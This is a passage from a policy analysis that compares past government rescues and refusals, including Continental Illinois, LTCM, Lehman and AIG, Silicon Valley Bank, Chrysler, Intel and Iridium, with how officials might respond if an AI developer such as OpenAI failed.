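| Silicon Valley Bank (2023) | 4 days | All depositors | Shareholders and some bondholders | $16.7 billion including Signature Bank, charged to other banks |

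The last column leaves out the risk the government took. A repaid loan costs nothing in the end, but a private lender would have charged far more for it or refused to make it.

### Continental Illinois and "too big to fail"

Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the United States. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* describes how the bank nearly tripled its lending to American businesses in five years, to more than $14 billion in 1981. It also bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982. Many of Penn Square's loans turned out to be almost worthless.

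The large banks that had bought Penn Square's loans asked regulators for an alternative to closing it and paying only the insured deposits. But they refused to put in their own money or give up their claims on it, so regulators closed the bank and the FDIC paid only the insured deposits. Two years later, officials rescued Continental, which had bought Penn Square's loans and was about a hundred times its size.

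Illinois law barred Continental from opening branches, so it had few ordinary savers and was vulnerable to a run. Insured deposits made up only about 15% of what it owed. It borrowed most of the rest from companies, other banks and foreign investors, who could withdraw their money at short notice. Around 7 May 1984, rumours spread that it was going bankrupt. Its main regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, took the unusual step of announcing that he knew of no significant change in the bank's condition, but depositors kept leaving. By 11 May the bank had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve, and over the weekend 16 other banks put together a $4.5 billion loan, but neither loan stopped the run. Continental lost about 30% of its funding in ten days.

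On 17 May, the regulators announced a temporary rescue. The FDIC and a group of banks lent Continental $2 billion at one percentage point above the government's borrowing cost, and the Fed promised any further cash the bank needed. More importantly, the FDIC guaranteed all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, even though the legal limit on deposit insurance was $100,000.

No other bank would buy Continental, and withdrawals resumed that summer. In July the FDIC agreed to take over $4.5 billion of bad loans and put in $1 billion of new capital, which gave it 80% of the parent company. It removed the top managers and the board, and shareholders lost almost everything. The parent company's bondholders were protected because their contracts prevented the FDIC from putting the capital directly into the bank, so it had to go through the parent. The FDIC eventually lost about $1.1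 billion, or 3% of the bank's assets.

Officials feared that Continental's failure would spread to other banks. At least 180 banks had large sums at stake in Continental, and it handled payments and other services for hundreds. The fear of contagion may have been exaggerated. According to Federal Reserve History, later studies of other banks' share prices found mixed but generally weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread.

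The rescue also ended the FDIC's attempt to make a no-bailout promise credible. The FDIC had recently begun paying uninsured depositors at some failed banks only part of their money, so that large depositors would watch their banks more closely. It had hoped to extend this policy to banks of every size, but abandoned it within days when Continental became the first very large bank to get into trouble under it.

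At a congressional hearing that autumn, the Comptroller admitted that the government had no way to manage the failure of the largest banks. Representative Stewart McKinney replied that there was now "a new kind of bank" called too big to fail. The phrase stuck, but the Cleveland Fed traces the practice to earlier bailouts in 1972, 1974 and 1980.

The FDIC thinks "too big to liquidate" would have been more accurate, because Continental's owners and managers did lose their positions.

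Regulators had a chance to act sooner. After Penn Square failed, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker urged Continental's directors to change its management and lending. The directors refused and warned that regulators would be to blame if the change destroyed the bank. Intervening during the boom years would have been even harder. Charles Partee, a Fed governor, said that holding back a bank while it was making good money was "just not going to be acceptable".

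### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that bet on small price differences between similar investments. At the end of 1997, it owed about $30 for every $1 of its own capital, so it could be wiped out if its holdings lost little more than 3% of their value. In August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying its debts, and prices moved against LTCM in almost all its markets at once. The fund lost 44% of its value that month. By September it had lost almost 90% of its capital for the year, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors.

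On 2 September, LTCM told its investors about the losses and asked for new money, but it could not raise enough. On 20 September, officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited its offices and learned that its positions were much larger than other traders imagined. Two days later, the New York Fed invited Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan to a meeting, and more firms soon joined.

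An investor group led by Warren Buffett offered to buy out the fund on 23 September, but the offer lapsed within hours. That evening, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in $3.625 billion for 90% of the fund. Fleming and Liu report in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* that the terms required the partners to keep running the fund on limited salaries, without bonuses and under the new owners' supervision. The fund sold most of its positions and had repaid the 14 firms by the end of 1999.

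LTCM had more than 75 trading partners, some of which might together have lost several billion dollars. William McDonough, who led the New York Fed, told Congress that these losses alone would not have justified the Fed's involvement (McDonough, 1998). He said the Fed stepped in because it worried that a rush to sell would hurt investors who had never dealt with LTCM, and that lending to businesses would dry up. He added that his judgement "may well have been different" if markets had not just been through the August shock.

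McDonough also stressed that the Fed had spent no public money. His superior, Alan Greenspan, told the same hearing that the Fed had made no promises and pressured no one (Federal Reserve, 1998). A bank might still find it hard to refuse an invitation from a central bank that supervises it, but two of the firms in the talks refused, and the rescue went ahead without them.

The Fed helped mainly by getting the creditors into one room. Each creditor would have been better off if the others had paid, but there were few enough of them to see who was contributing, and all of them stood to lose from a disorderly collapse. OpenAI has similarly few large suppliers and investors, such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and SoftBank. The Treasury could call them to a similar meeting without asking Congress for money.

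An AI developer's backers would face a harder decision than LTCM's creditors did. LTCM needed cash only until it could sell its investments, and each sale brought money back, whereas a developer would spend the money. At this year's rate of outflow, the $3.625 billion that LTCM's creditors put in would last OpenAI about 29 days. Its backers would have to believe in the business or fund it only long enough to sell it.

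### The rescues of 2008

Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big American investment banks, paid for its mortgage investments partly with loans it had to renew every night. In the second week of March 2008, lenders stopped renewing them. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the company that weekend, after the Fed promised to finance some of its riskier mortgage assets. The Fed's share was $29 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Containing Financial Crisis*. Shareholders eventually received $10 a share, a small fraction of the price a year earlier.

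The deal divided the Senate Banking Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bear Stearns*, the chairman, Chris Dodd, argued that the Fed had been right to prevent wider damage, while the senior Republican, Richard Shelby, feared that other large firms would now expect help.

Most observers expected Lehman Brothers to be next. It was larger than Bear Stearns, had invested heavily in property and also depended on short-term loans. Its managers and creditors expected it to be treated similarly to Bear Stearns, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy and the Financial Crisis*. Bank of America and Barclays considered buying it, but neither could get the protection against losses that JPMorgan had received. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008.

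The next day, the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage investments, and had to hand over cash as those investments lost value. It had set aside no capital for this because no regulator had required any, according to the official inquiry into the crisis, quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2011). When rating agencies cut AIG's credit rating on 15 September, it needed more cash than it had.

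In return for the loan, the government took almost 80% of AIG, leaving its shareholders with about a fifth. The banks that had bought protection from AIG were paid in full. The U.S. Congress's oversight panel recorded several more rounds of aid, up to April 2009. The government committed $182 billion in all and got back about $23 billion more than it paid out.

### Why officials refused Lehman and helped AIG

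Officials have said that they had no legal way to rescue Lehman. The Fed could lend only against adequate collateral, and in their view Lehman did not have enough, while AIG could pledge profitable insurance companies. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, told the official inquiry that a loan would not have saved Lehman and would have cost taxpayers tens of billions of dollars.

Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, rejects this explanation in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016). From the emails and testimony gathered by the inquiry and the bankruptcy court, he concludes that the Fed had the legal authority to rescue Lehman, and that doubts about its authority were not the reason it held back. His best evidence is in *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support* (2018), which reports that officials discussed lending to Lehman at length before the bankruptcy but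 hardly mentioned collateral or the law until afterwards.

Ball thinks the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, made the decision, although he had no legal authority over Fed lending. In passages quoted in niepelt.ch's *Could the Fed have Rescued Lehman Brothers?*, Ball argues that strong political opposition to rescues influenced Paulson, and that neither Paulson nor the Fed foresaw how much damage the failure would do. Phil Angelides, who chaired the inquiry, also called the refusal a "conscious policy decision", according to HousingWire's *Crisis panel chair*.

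The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission listed financial, political, practical and philosophical reasons why the government did not rescue Lehman. The main practical reason was that Lehman had no buyer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the government rescued AIG, which had no buyer either.

Ball's evidence makes it hard to believe that the law alone stopped the Fed, but it doesn't prove that Lehman would have repaid a loan. The Lehman and AIG decisions are also hard to compare because officials decided on AIG after a day of market panic, which gave them much more reason to fear another failure. In the terms used earlier, Lehman's bankruptcy raised D, the damage from letting AIG fail.

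A developer would struggle to get help under either account. If help depends on collateral, a company with rented servers and models that may soon be obsolete looks more like Lehman than AIG. If it depends on politics, the developer would have to ask at a time when AI companies are unpopular, and its best chance would come after another failure had frightened officials.

### Panic and the Troubled Asset Relief Program

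Treating similar firms differently made the panic worse. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that rescuing Bear Stearns, refusing to rescue Lehman and then saving AIG had increased uncertainty. As in the run model described earlier, lenders who are almost sure of a rescue have no reason to withdraw their money from any firm, but once they doubt a rescue, they withdraw it from the weaker ones.

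The government had refused to help Lehman, but it soon had to help people who had lent to the firm. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, held Lehman's debt, and on 16 September it announced that its shares were worth less than the dollar investors had paid for each. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, including ones that had never lent to Lehman. On 19 September, the Treasury offered to guarantee existing investments in money market funds.

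Paulson then asked Congress for $700 billion. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) was meant to buy bad mortgage investments, but the Treasury soon used it to buy shares in banks. TARP paid out about $444 billion, at a net cost to taxpayers of about $31 billion. It made a profit on its investments in banks but not on its aid to carmakers and homeowners.

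The government also helped banks that were still open. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) describes a government guarantee covering part of the losses on $306 billion of Citigroup's assets. The government received shares as its fee and never had to pay out. Officials had refused to help one investment bank in September, but by January they had offered Bank of America a similar guarantee on $118 billion of assets, before investors had turned against it.

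### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, as its customers deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of it into government and mortgage bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Start-ups were also finding it harder to raise new funding, so they withdrew deposits to pay their bills, and the bank had to sell bonds to cover the withdrawals.

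On 8 March 2023, the bank said it had lost $1.8 billion on these sales and needed to raise capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, a quarter of all its deposits, according to the DFPI (2023), California's financial regulator. The bank ended the day $958 million short of cash. Managers expected customers to ask for another $100 billion the following morning, but the regulator closed the bank first.

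The *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023), issued by the bank's regulator, DFPI, describes the bank as being in sound condition before 9 March. But the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* found that the bank had failed its own tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis, and had dropped its protection against rising interest rates. It also faulted the Fed's supervisors, who had noticed some of these problems but did too little to get them fixed. The Fed's account is more convincing, since a bank can pay every customer on time until too many ask for their money at once.

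US law insured each customer's deposits up to $250,000. For a start-up with $20 million at the bank and a payroll of $1 million a month, this would have covered about a week's wages. On Sunday 12 March, two days after the bank closed, officials announced that all depositors could withdraw all their money the next morning. They gave the same guarantee to depositors at Signature Bank in New York, which regulators had closed that day. Shareholders and some bondholders got no protection, and the senior managers lost their jobs, according to the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023).

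FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) estimates that protecting the uninsured depositors of both banks cost $16.7 billion. The two banks held $231 billion of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, so the loss was about 7% of that amount. The FDIC has charged this loss to 110 banking organisations, most of which had nothing to do with either failure. The final cost could be up to $1.7 billion lower if the FDIC wins a lawsuit against the successor to Silicon Valley Bank's parent company.

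The Congressional Research Service doubts that the failure of two mid-sized banks would have done much harm by itself. The danger was that large depositors would also pull their money from other banks, though those banks might have withstood the withdrawals. Officials intervened before anyone could find out, which gave large depositors less reason to worry about where they keep their money.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure is the closest banking case to an AI funding crisis, because it started with technology companies that were struggling to raise new money. If investors stopped funding AI start-ups, those companies would spend down their deposits, and a bank that served many of them could lose cash for months before anyone panicked. Supervisors who looked only at banks' loans to AI companies would miss this risk.

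In the rescue, officials protected start-ups' bank deposits but did not help start-ups that had already spent their money, although many of those also had staff to pay that week. A developer whose bank failed would probably get its deposits back, but the rescue is not a precedent for helping a developer whose investors had stopped funding it.

### What developers and their lenders share with banks

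Banks received help because other people needed the money held in them, often the same day. The table compares an AI developer with two kinds of lender to data centres.

| What made banks special | Developer | Private credit fund | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditors can demand their money at once | No | Partly | Yes |
| Other companies' payments pass through it | No | No | Yes |
| Many similar firms would suffer the same losses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
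| Selling its assets in a hurry lowers prices for others | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| The industry pays into a fund that covers failures | No | No | Yes, for deposits |

AI developers fully share only one of these features: a slump in demand for AI would hurt several of them at once. A developer has few investments to sell off quickly. Its customers depend on it, much as small banks depended on Continental for services, but they can usually switch to a rival within weeks, whereas a company whose bank has closed may be unable to pay its staff that week.

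Private credit funds are closer to banks, since some have promised their borrowers credit on demand. Many, however, can limit withdrawals by their investors. If several funds sold seized chips at once, they could force down prices, as LTCM's trading partners might have done by selling bonds.

Unlike banks, AI developers and private credit funds don't process other companies' payments or have an industry fund to pay for a rescue. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, officials could say that taxpayers would bear no loss because the law let them recover the losses from other banks. No law lets them charge Anthropic and Google for a rescue of OpenAI, so the money would have to come from taxpayers, which makes a rescue harder to defend.

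The AI companies most like AIG may be those that guarantee other companies' debts. Banks were relying on AIG to cover their losses, even though it had no depositors, and it had to pay when the whole financial system was in trouble. Chipmakers that promise lenders a minimum price for used chips have taken on a similar risk, although on a smaller scale as far as anyone knows. A large technology company like Meta can cover its guarantees from a far larger income than AIG had, but a weaker guarantor might not be able to pay.

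### Who would get help after a developer failed

In these cases, officials reliably protected bank depositors. They helped other creditors when they feared a panic would spread, and shareholders lost most or all of their money in every rescue. Under the same approach, officials would have few people to protect at a developer with as little debt as OpenAI, except the lenders financing its data centres.

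If a developer failed while markets were calm, officials would probably leave its investors and suppliers to deal with the failure. Officials might bring them together, as they did for LTCM, but McDonough's testimony suggests that they would do this only if they feared wider damage. They would have little reason to fear it if customers had simply moved to a rival.

If the developer failed during a general slump in AI, its lenders would be much more likely to get help. Banks could borrow from the Fed within a day. Funds would probably have to wait until investors were withdrawing from many of them at once, as happened with money market funds after Lehman failed. The developer could still go bankrupt, because supporting its lenders would remove one of the main reasons to save it.

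One reason to expect more intervention is that officials have repeatedly gone further than they planned. The FDIC had been trying to make large depositors share losses when it guaranteed all of Continental's depositors, and the Fed rescued AIG a day after letting Lehman fail. But in both cases officials already had the powers they used. Congress has since barred the Fed from lending to a single failing company as it did to AIG, so rescuing an AI developer would probably require a new law. Even in 2008, with the whole financial system in danger, Congress took two weeks to pass a rescue plan and voted it down once before approving it.

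## Rescues and refusals in other industries

Congress has occasionally passed laws to rescue single companies. In the 1970s it created four rescue programmes, for Lockheed, Chrysler, New York City and the bankrupt railways of the Northeast. GAO's *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984) compares them and calls Congress "highly selective". The Lockheed law mattered most to later applicants because it showed that the government would sometimes help a failing company, which removed what GAO calls a "fundamental roadblock" to aid for New York City and Chrysler.

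The table compares eight cases. The last column gives direct costs in the money of the time.

| Case | What officials wanted to keep | Could a rival supply it? | What owners lost | Main conditions | Direct public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Central (1970), then Conrail (1976) | Rail service in the Northeast and Midwest | Partly, by road | Their railway, in return for compensation | Few until 1981, then cuts to wages and services | About $7 billion, before the sale of Conrail |
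| Rolls-Royce (1971) | Jet engines | Not in time for Lockheed | The engine business | State ownership until 1987 | Purchase price and development costs |
| Lockheed (1971) | Jobs and military aircraft | Partly | Dividends | Collateral, with banks ranking behind the government | None |
| Chrysler (1980) | Jobs and tanks | Cars yes, tanks no | Dividends and some of the later gains | Sacrifices by lenders, workers and suppliers | None, and $311 million from share warrants |
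| Iridium (2000) | Satellite phones that work anywhere | No | Almost everything | A new owner | $72 million over two years, in return for service |
| WorldCom (2002) | Phone and internet service | Partly | Everything | Those of ordinary bankruptcy | No rescue |
| General Motors and Chrysler (2008–09) | Jobs and parts suppliers | Partly, over time | Almost everything | Bankruptcy, new managers, lower costs | About $10 billion |
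| Intel (2025) | Advanced chipmaking | Not by another US company | About a tenth of the company | A penalty for giving up control of its factories | $8.9 billion in grants, in return for shares |

Shareholders kept most of what they had only at Lockheed, at Chrysler in 1980 and at Intel. All three supplied the armed forces, and none had yet filed for bankruptcy.

### Lockheed and Rolls-Royce

Lockheed was the largest US defence contractor when it decided in the 1960s to return to making airliners. It underestimated the cost of its new wide-bodied jet, the L-1011 TriStar. It then lost $484 million over several years in disputes about military contracts. GAO thinks Lockheed would probably have managed without help if its engine supplier had not failed.

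Rolls-Royce was the only maker of the engine for Lockheed's Tristar. Technical problems had pushed it close to insolvency by late 1970, when the British government agreed to provide £42 million and 24 banks another £18 million, according to Aviation Week's *Nearly 50 Years Apart, Lockheed Bailout Resonates During Boeing Crisis*. Rolls-Royce still went bankrupt on 4 February 1971 (Heitmann 2023, *Rolls-Royce Declares Bankruptcy*). Lockheed's talks with its own banks about $600 million of new finance then broke down.

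Each company now needed the other to survive. Lockheed couldn't deliver the Tristar without engines. The British government, which had nationalised the engine business, would not promise to produce them unless it knew Lockheed would build the aircraft. In August 1971 Congress ended the deadlock by agreeing to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed. Banks then restructured $400 million of credit and airlines paid $100 million in advance, so the public guarantee covered a third of the $750 million package.

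Both houses of Congress approved the loan guarantee for Lockheed by very narrow margins. In his *Statement About Senate Approval of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1971), President Richard Nixon said it would save tens of thousands of jobs and keep the country's largest defence contractor working. Supporters also argued that without Lockheed, only Boeing and McDonnell Douglas would be left to make large airliners.

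GAO found that Lockheed had forecast needing only $150 million of guaranteed loans, but came to expect to use all $250 million as the Tristar's costs rose. The government was well protected, though. GAO's *Implementation of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1977) reports that Lockheed had pledged assets worth $178.7 million in 1975, and that the guarantee fund had accrued $6.6 million by September 1976. The guarantee ended in October 1977, when 24 banks replaced it with an ordinary credit line of $100 million.

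The government lost nothing, but the Tristar was a commercial failure, and Lockheed stopped making it in 1984. A lender to OpenAI could likewise be repaid from a successful part of the business, even if the project that caused the crisis never makes money.

A developer and a data-centre company can also depend on each other. If a data-centre company ran out of money halfway through constructing a building for OpenAI, its lenders would want proof that OpenAI could pay the rent before they financed the rest. OpenAI's investors might want to see the building finished first. A government asked to help either company would have to judge the finances of both. But OpenAI rents from several suppliers and can move its models to other servers with some work, whereas Lockheed would have had to redesign the TriStar to fit a different engine.

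### Chrysler's loan guarantees

GAO describes Lockheed's problem as a shortage of cash. Officials had to ask whether Chrysler could ever support itself. Chrysler's share of the US car market had fallen from 16% in 1967 to 8.6% in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* (2008). The company was slow to make small cars and could not spread the cost of meeting safety and pollution rules over as many vehicles as its larger rivals could. It lost $1.1 billion in 1979 and $1.7 billion in 1980.

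Supporters of a rescue relied on a forecast that Chrysler's collapse would soon eliminate 500,000 jobs. Chrysler employed 134,000 people, so most of the predicted losses were at other businesses. Opponents replied that General Motors and Ford would gain some of Chrysler's sales, and that other companies would use the money investors would have lent to Chrysler. If Ford had made more cars, it would have bought more parts, so the forecast was probably too high. The army depended on Chrysler for its main battle tank, but opponents argued that the tank business was profitable and would survive bankruptcy under a new owner.

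Most people GAO interviewed thought Chrysler would have had to close if it had gone bankrupt, because few customers would buy a car from a company that might not be there to honour the warranty. An AI developer would have this problem to a lesser degree. A business that pays monthly for access to a model risks little by staying another month, though one about to build its customer service around that model or sign a three-year contract has more reason to go elsewhere.

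Congress authorised $1.5 billion of guarantees, of which Chrysler used $1.2 billion. In return, Chrysler had to find at least $1.43 billion from those who would benefit from its survival, including banks, suppliers, dealers, workers and state governments. A board led by the Treasury secretary had to approve its business plans, any asset sale above $5 million and any contract of $10 million or more. Chrysler also gave the government warrants to buy 14.4 million of its shares at $13 each.

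Chrysler repaid the loans in 1983, seven years before the deadline, and bought back the warrants for $311 million. The government's apparent profit excludes the help Chrysler got from trade policy, which never appeared in the federal budget. From 1981 Japan limited its car exports to the United States under US pressure, which let American carmakers charge more, so their customers paid for part of Chrysler's recovery. If Washington restricted cheap foreign AI models after rescuing an American developer, the developer's customers would bear a similar cost.

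The Heritage Foundation's *The Chrysler Bail-Out Bust* argues that the rescue didn't really prevent a bankruptcy, since creditors had to accept large losses just as they would have in court. That is largely right, and it also counts in favour of the programme's terms. GAO advises that future rescues demand such sacrifices, but not expect creditors to give up more than they would lose in a bankruptcy. In the earlier example of a rejected cloud contract, the cloud company lost $12 billion when the developer went bankrupt, so it should be willing to give up anything less than that to prevent the bankruptcy. But if it believes the government will never let the developer fail, it has no reason to give up anything.

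Chrysler asked for help in July 1979, and President Jimmy Carter signed the rescue law the following January. GAO (1984) contrasts the long public debate over Chrysler with the rescue of Continental Illinois, which bank regulators were said to have arranged behind closed doors. A developer that needed a new law would face the same kind of debate. At this year's rate, OpenAI would use up more than $22 billion in six months, so it would have to ask long before its cash ran out, and every supplier would then know it was in trouble.

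### General Motors and Chrysler in the financial crisis

Chrysler needed help again in 2008, as did General Motors. General Motors' share of US car sales fell from 45% in 1980 to 19.5% in 2009. The financial crisis also cut total US sales from about 17 million cars a year to 9 million.

A bill to rescue US carmakers failed in the Senate on 11 December 2008. Eight days later, President George W. Bush announced loans to General Motors and Chrysler from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which Congress had created for the financial system. The Obama administration put in more money but required both companies to go through bankruptcy in 2009. The Treasury spent about $80 billion on the carmakers and their finance companies and got back about $70 billion.

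The carmakers were lucky that hundreds of billions of dollars were already available under a loosely written law. An AI developer that failed to win a vote in Congress today would have no comparable fund to draw on. The unspent money under the Defense Production Act is about $400 million at most.

Whether the two carmakers would have survived without public money is still disputed. Ron Bloom, who worked on the rescue for the Obama administration, told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that ordinary bankruptcy would have worked if the carmakers had declined slowly in a healthy economy. He thinks the crisis justified an exception, because a shock of that size would have badly hurt all but the strongest companies. The Mercatus Center's *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* concludes that ordinary bankruptcy might well have saved both carmakers, perhaps with less intrusive government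 help.

The disagreement depends mainly on who would have lent to the carmakers during the bankruptcy. They needed tens of billions of dollars to keep their factories open, when the largest banks had just taken public money themselves. Bloom's argument for a government loan is therefore strong, but it doesn't settle who should have borne the losses. Chrysler's secured lenders recovered 29 cents on the dollar, while a health fund for retired union members received more than half of the new company. The government could have lent the money and let the court decide more of how to divide the losses.

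Ford got through the crisis without rescue loans because it had borrowed heavily beforehand. Its chief executive still asked Congress to help his competitors, because they bought parts from many of the same suppliers as Ford. If General Motors had closed, some of those suppliers would have failed, and Ford's production lines might have stopped.

Anthropic could be in Ford's position if OpenAI failed, because Amazon supplies both companies. But unlike a small maker of car seats, Amazon would survive the loss of one customer. Anthropic would therefore have less reason than Ford to support a rescue, and could reasonably complain that public money was keeping a competitor's prices low. GAO advises Congress to count such harm to healthy competitors against any rescue.

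### Intel

The government took its stake in Intel while the company still had money. Congress had already promised Intel grants to build chip factories. Intel describes itself as the only company that both develops and makes the most advanced logic chips in the United States.

Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration paused the rest. In August, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, then met him at the White House. About a week later, a Commerce Department lawyer offered to release $8.9 billion in return for roughly a tenth of the company, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). A summary prepared for Intel's directors recorded the lawyer's warning that refusal "will have consequences". The board found the terms unattractive but approved them within days.

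These details come from an Intel shareholder's lawsuit against the board and the Commerce Department. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. The government argues that the law behind the grants allows such a deal.

The government received 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, below the market price, which gave it an immediate paper gain of $1.9 billion (Price and Liedtke, 2025, *Trump's Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain*). It has no board seat and has agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. This would make it expensive for Intel to sell control of the factories, but the announced terms don't limit Intel's debts. Officials seem to have cared more about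 where advanced chips are made than about whether Intel was financially sound.

The value of the government's Intel stake fell from about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 to $24 billion on 6 November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). The lower figure is still well over twice what the government paid, but anyone who had counted on the June value to repay the cost of a future rescue would have been $37 billion short.

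OpenAI and Anthropic have no large unpaid grants for officials to withhold, but they need other things from the government, such as power connections for data centres and permission to sell their models abroad. An administration that wanted shares in a developer could use these needs as leverage even if the developer was still paying its bills.

### Penn Central and Conrail

Penn Central was the largest transport company in the United States when it asked for emergency help in May 1970. The government considered having the Defense Department guarantee $200 million of loans under the Defense Production Act. Members of Congress objected to bailing out a private company and its creditors, and to using defence money to do it. Penn Central filed for bankruptcy in June.

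Penn Central's trains kept running because railway bankruptcy law did not let the company shut down, even though it lost more money by operating than it would have by closing. Other railways in the region were failing too. In January 1974 Congress decided to combine eight bankrupt or nearly bankrupt railways into a new company, Conrail, which took over the lines in April 1976. The first aid package was $2.1 billion, but the total reached about $7 billion.

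Conrail needed changes in the law as well as federal money to become profitable. *The Creation of Conrail* treats federal regulation of the railways as one cause of the crisis and describes later laws meant to correct it. A 1980 act loosened regulation, and a 1981 act released Conrail from running commuter trains and set a target of $200 million a year in wage concessions. According to *Trains*, Conrail made a profit for 1981 and kept improving. The government sold it to the public in March 1987 at $28 a share, raising about $1.6 billion, less than a quarter of what the government had put in.

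The refusal of a $200 million guarantee in 1970 does not by itself explain the $7 billion that taxpayers later paid. Penn Central lost $102 million in the first quarter of 1970 alone, so $200 million would have covered its losses for about six months. The railroad would still have needed to cut costs and run fewer unprofitable trains. Because of the refusal, taxpayers did not have to protect Penn Central's shareholders, though they still paid for its trains.

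If officials decided that a developer's models had to stay available whatever they cost, the government could end up where it was with Conrail. It would have to pay for servers and engineers every month, with little bargaining power over suppliers who knew it couldn't close the service. A loan with a fixed limit and a date for selling the business would be much safer.

### Iridium's satellites

Iridium offered phone calls by satellite from anywhere in the world. Motorola, its main backer, led construction of the 66-satellite network, which cost about $5 billion. When service began in November 1998, ordinary mobile phones had already taken most of the market. Iridium defaulted on $800 million of debt and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, according to Route Fifty's *Iridium halts service; feds seek alternatives* (2000).

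No suitable buyer had come forward by March 2000, and Iridium halted its service. Motorola planned to send the satellites out of orbit to burn up. Few federal users complained, because most of them had kept their Iridium phones only as a backup.

The Defense Department took a different view later that year. Its own communications satellites were overloaded, and Iridium was the only low-orbit system that covered the whole globe, as the Clinton Library notes. In December it signed a two-year, $72 million contract with investors who were buying Iridium out of bankruptcy, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000). The new owners paid $25 million, or half a cent for each dollar the system had cost. FlightGlobal puts the price at $6.5 million.

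The contract covered unlimited calls for up to 20,000 government users, which would have cost $1,800 per user per year if all 20,000 had used it. With this dependable income, the new company needed only another 40,000 subscribers to break even. US troops later relied on Iridium in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Pentagon got a working network for a tiny fraction of its original cost, without repaying Iridium's old lenders or shareholders.

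Of these cases, Iridium is the best precedent for saving an AI developer's operations. A buyer could acquire the trained models cheaply in bankruptcy, and a government agency could sign a contract large enough to make the purchase worthwhile. The government would not need a new rescue law, as long as the agency had money in its budget and a real use for the service.

But satellites already in orbit cost little to run compared with building and launching them. Models need expensive computing every time someone uses them. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion answering customers' requests in the first half of 2026, so $72 million would have covered less than six days. A government that wanted to keep access only for its own agencies would pay far less, although it would still have to pay for engineering staff and security.

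A bigger difficulty is how quickly a model can become outdated. No rival could match Iridium's coverage at the time, and none was likely to launch dozens of satellites in a few months. A frontier model may already have several competitors, and a better one may appear within weeks. The Pentagon would usually do better to buy a competitor's model than to keep a bankrupt developer's model running, unless it had built the old one into systems that were slow to change.

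### WorldCom and the telecoms bust

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they forecast. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with more than $30 billion, weeks after admitting to a huge accounting fraud. WorldCom ran the largest internet backbone in the United States and served many government agencies, according to CRN's *WorldCom's Sidgmore Says Bankruptcy Won't Interrupt Telecom Services*.

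The government let both companies go through bankruptcy without a rescue and concentrated on protecting service to customers. In *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2002), Michael Powell, chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told senators that the agency's first priority was preventing disruption for consumers. His staff were trying to get early warning of any company that might stop serving customers. Government Technology reported that he also told the senators there was no "crisis in the provision of services".

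Global Crossing's chief executive said that bankruptcy had not affected "a single customer", according to BBC News. He had an interest in saying so, but WorldCom's later history supports the claim that a large network can keep running through bankruptcy. WorldCom's shareholders received nothing, but the company left bankruptcy in April 2004 as MCI, and Verizon bought it in 2006.

WorldCom could pay its staff and suppliers during bankruptcy partly because private lenders were willing to lend to it. On the day it filed, it had tentatively arranged up to $2 billion in new loans, according to eWEEK's *FCC Gives WorldCom Stern Warning*. General Motors could not count on private loans in 2009. Credit conditions could therefore matter more than company size for a bankrupt AI developer.

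The FCC could order telephone companies to keep their services running, but its authority over internet services was unclear. Powell told senators that he might not be able to stop WorldCom from closing its internet backbone (Mathews 2002, *FCC on UUNET*), and he asked Congress for more authority the same day. No US agency has the power over AI models that the FCC has over telephone service. If a developer decided to shut down a model that hospitals or banks relied on, those customers would probably have to rely mostly on their contracts and the bankruptcy judge for protection.

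### Why chips are worse collateral than fibre

The telecoms build-out resembles the AI build-out. Equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent money to their customers, much as chipmakers now invest in theirs, and companies in both booms built far ahead of demand. But US telecoms investment peaked at roughly $120 billion a year, far less than the about $448 billion that the largest technology companies spent in 2025.

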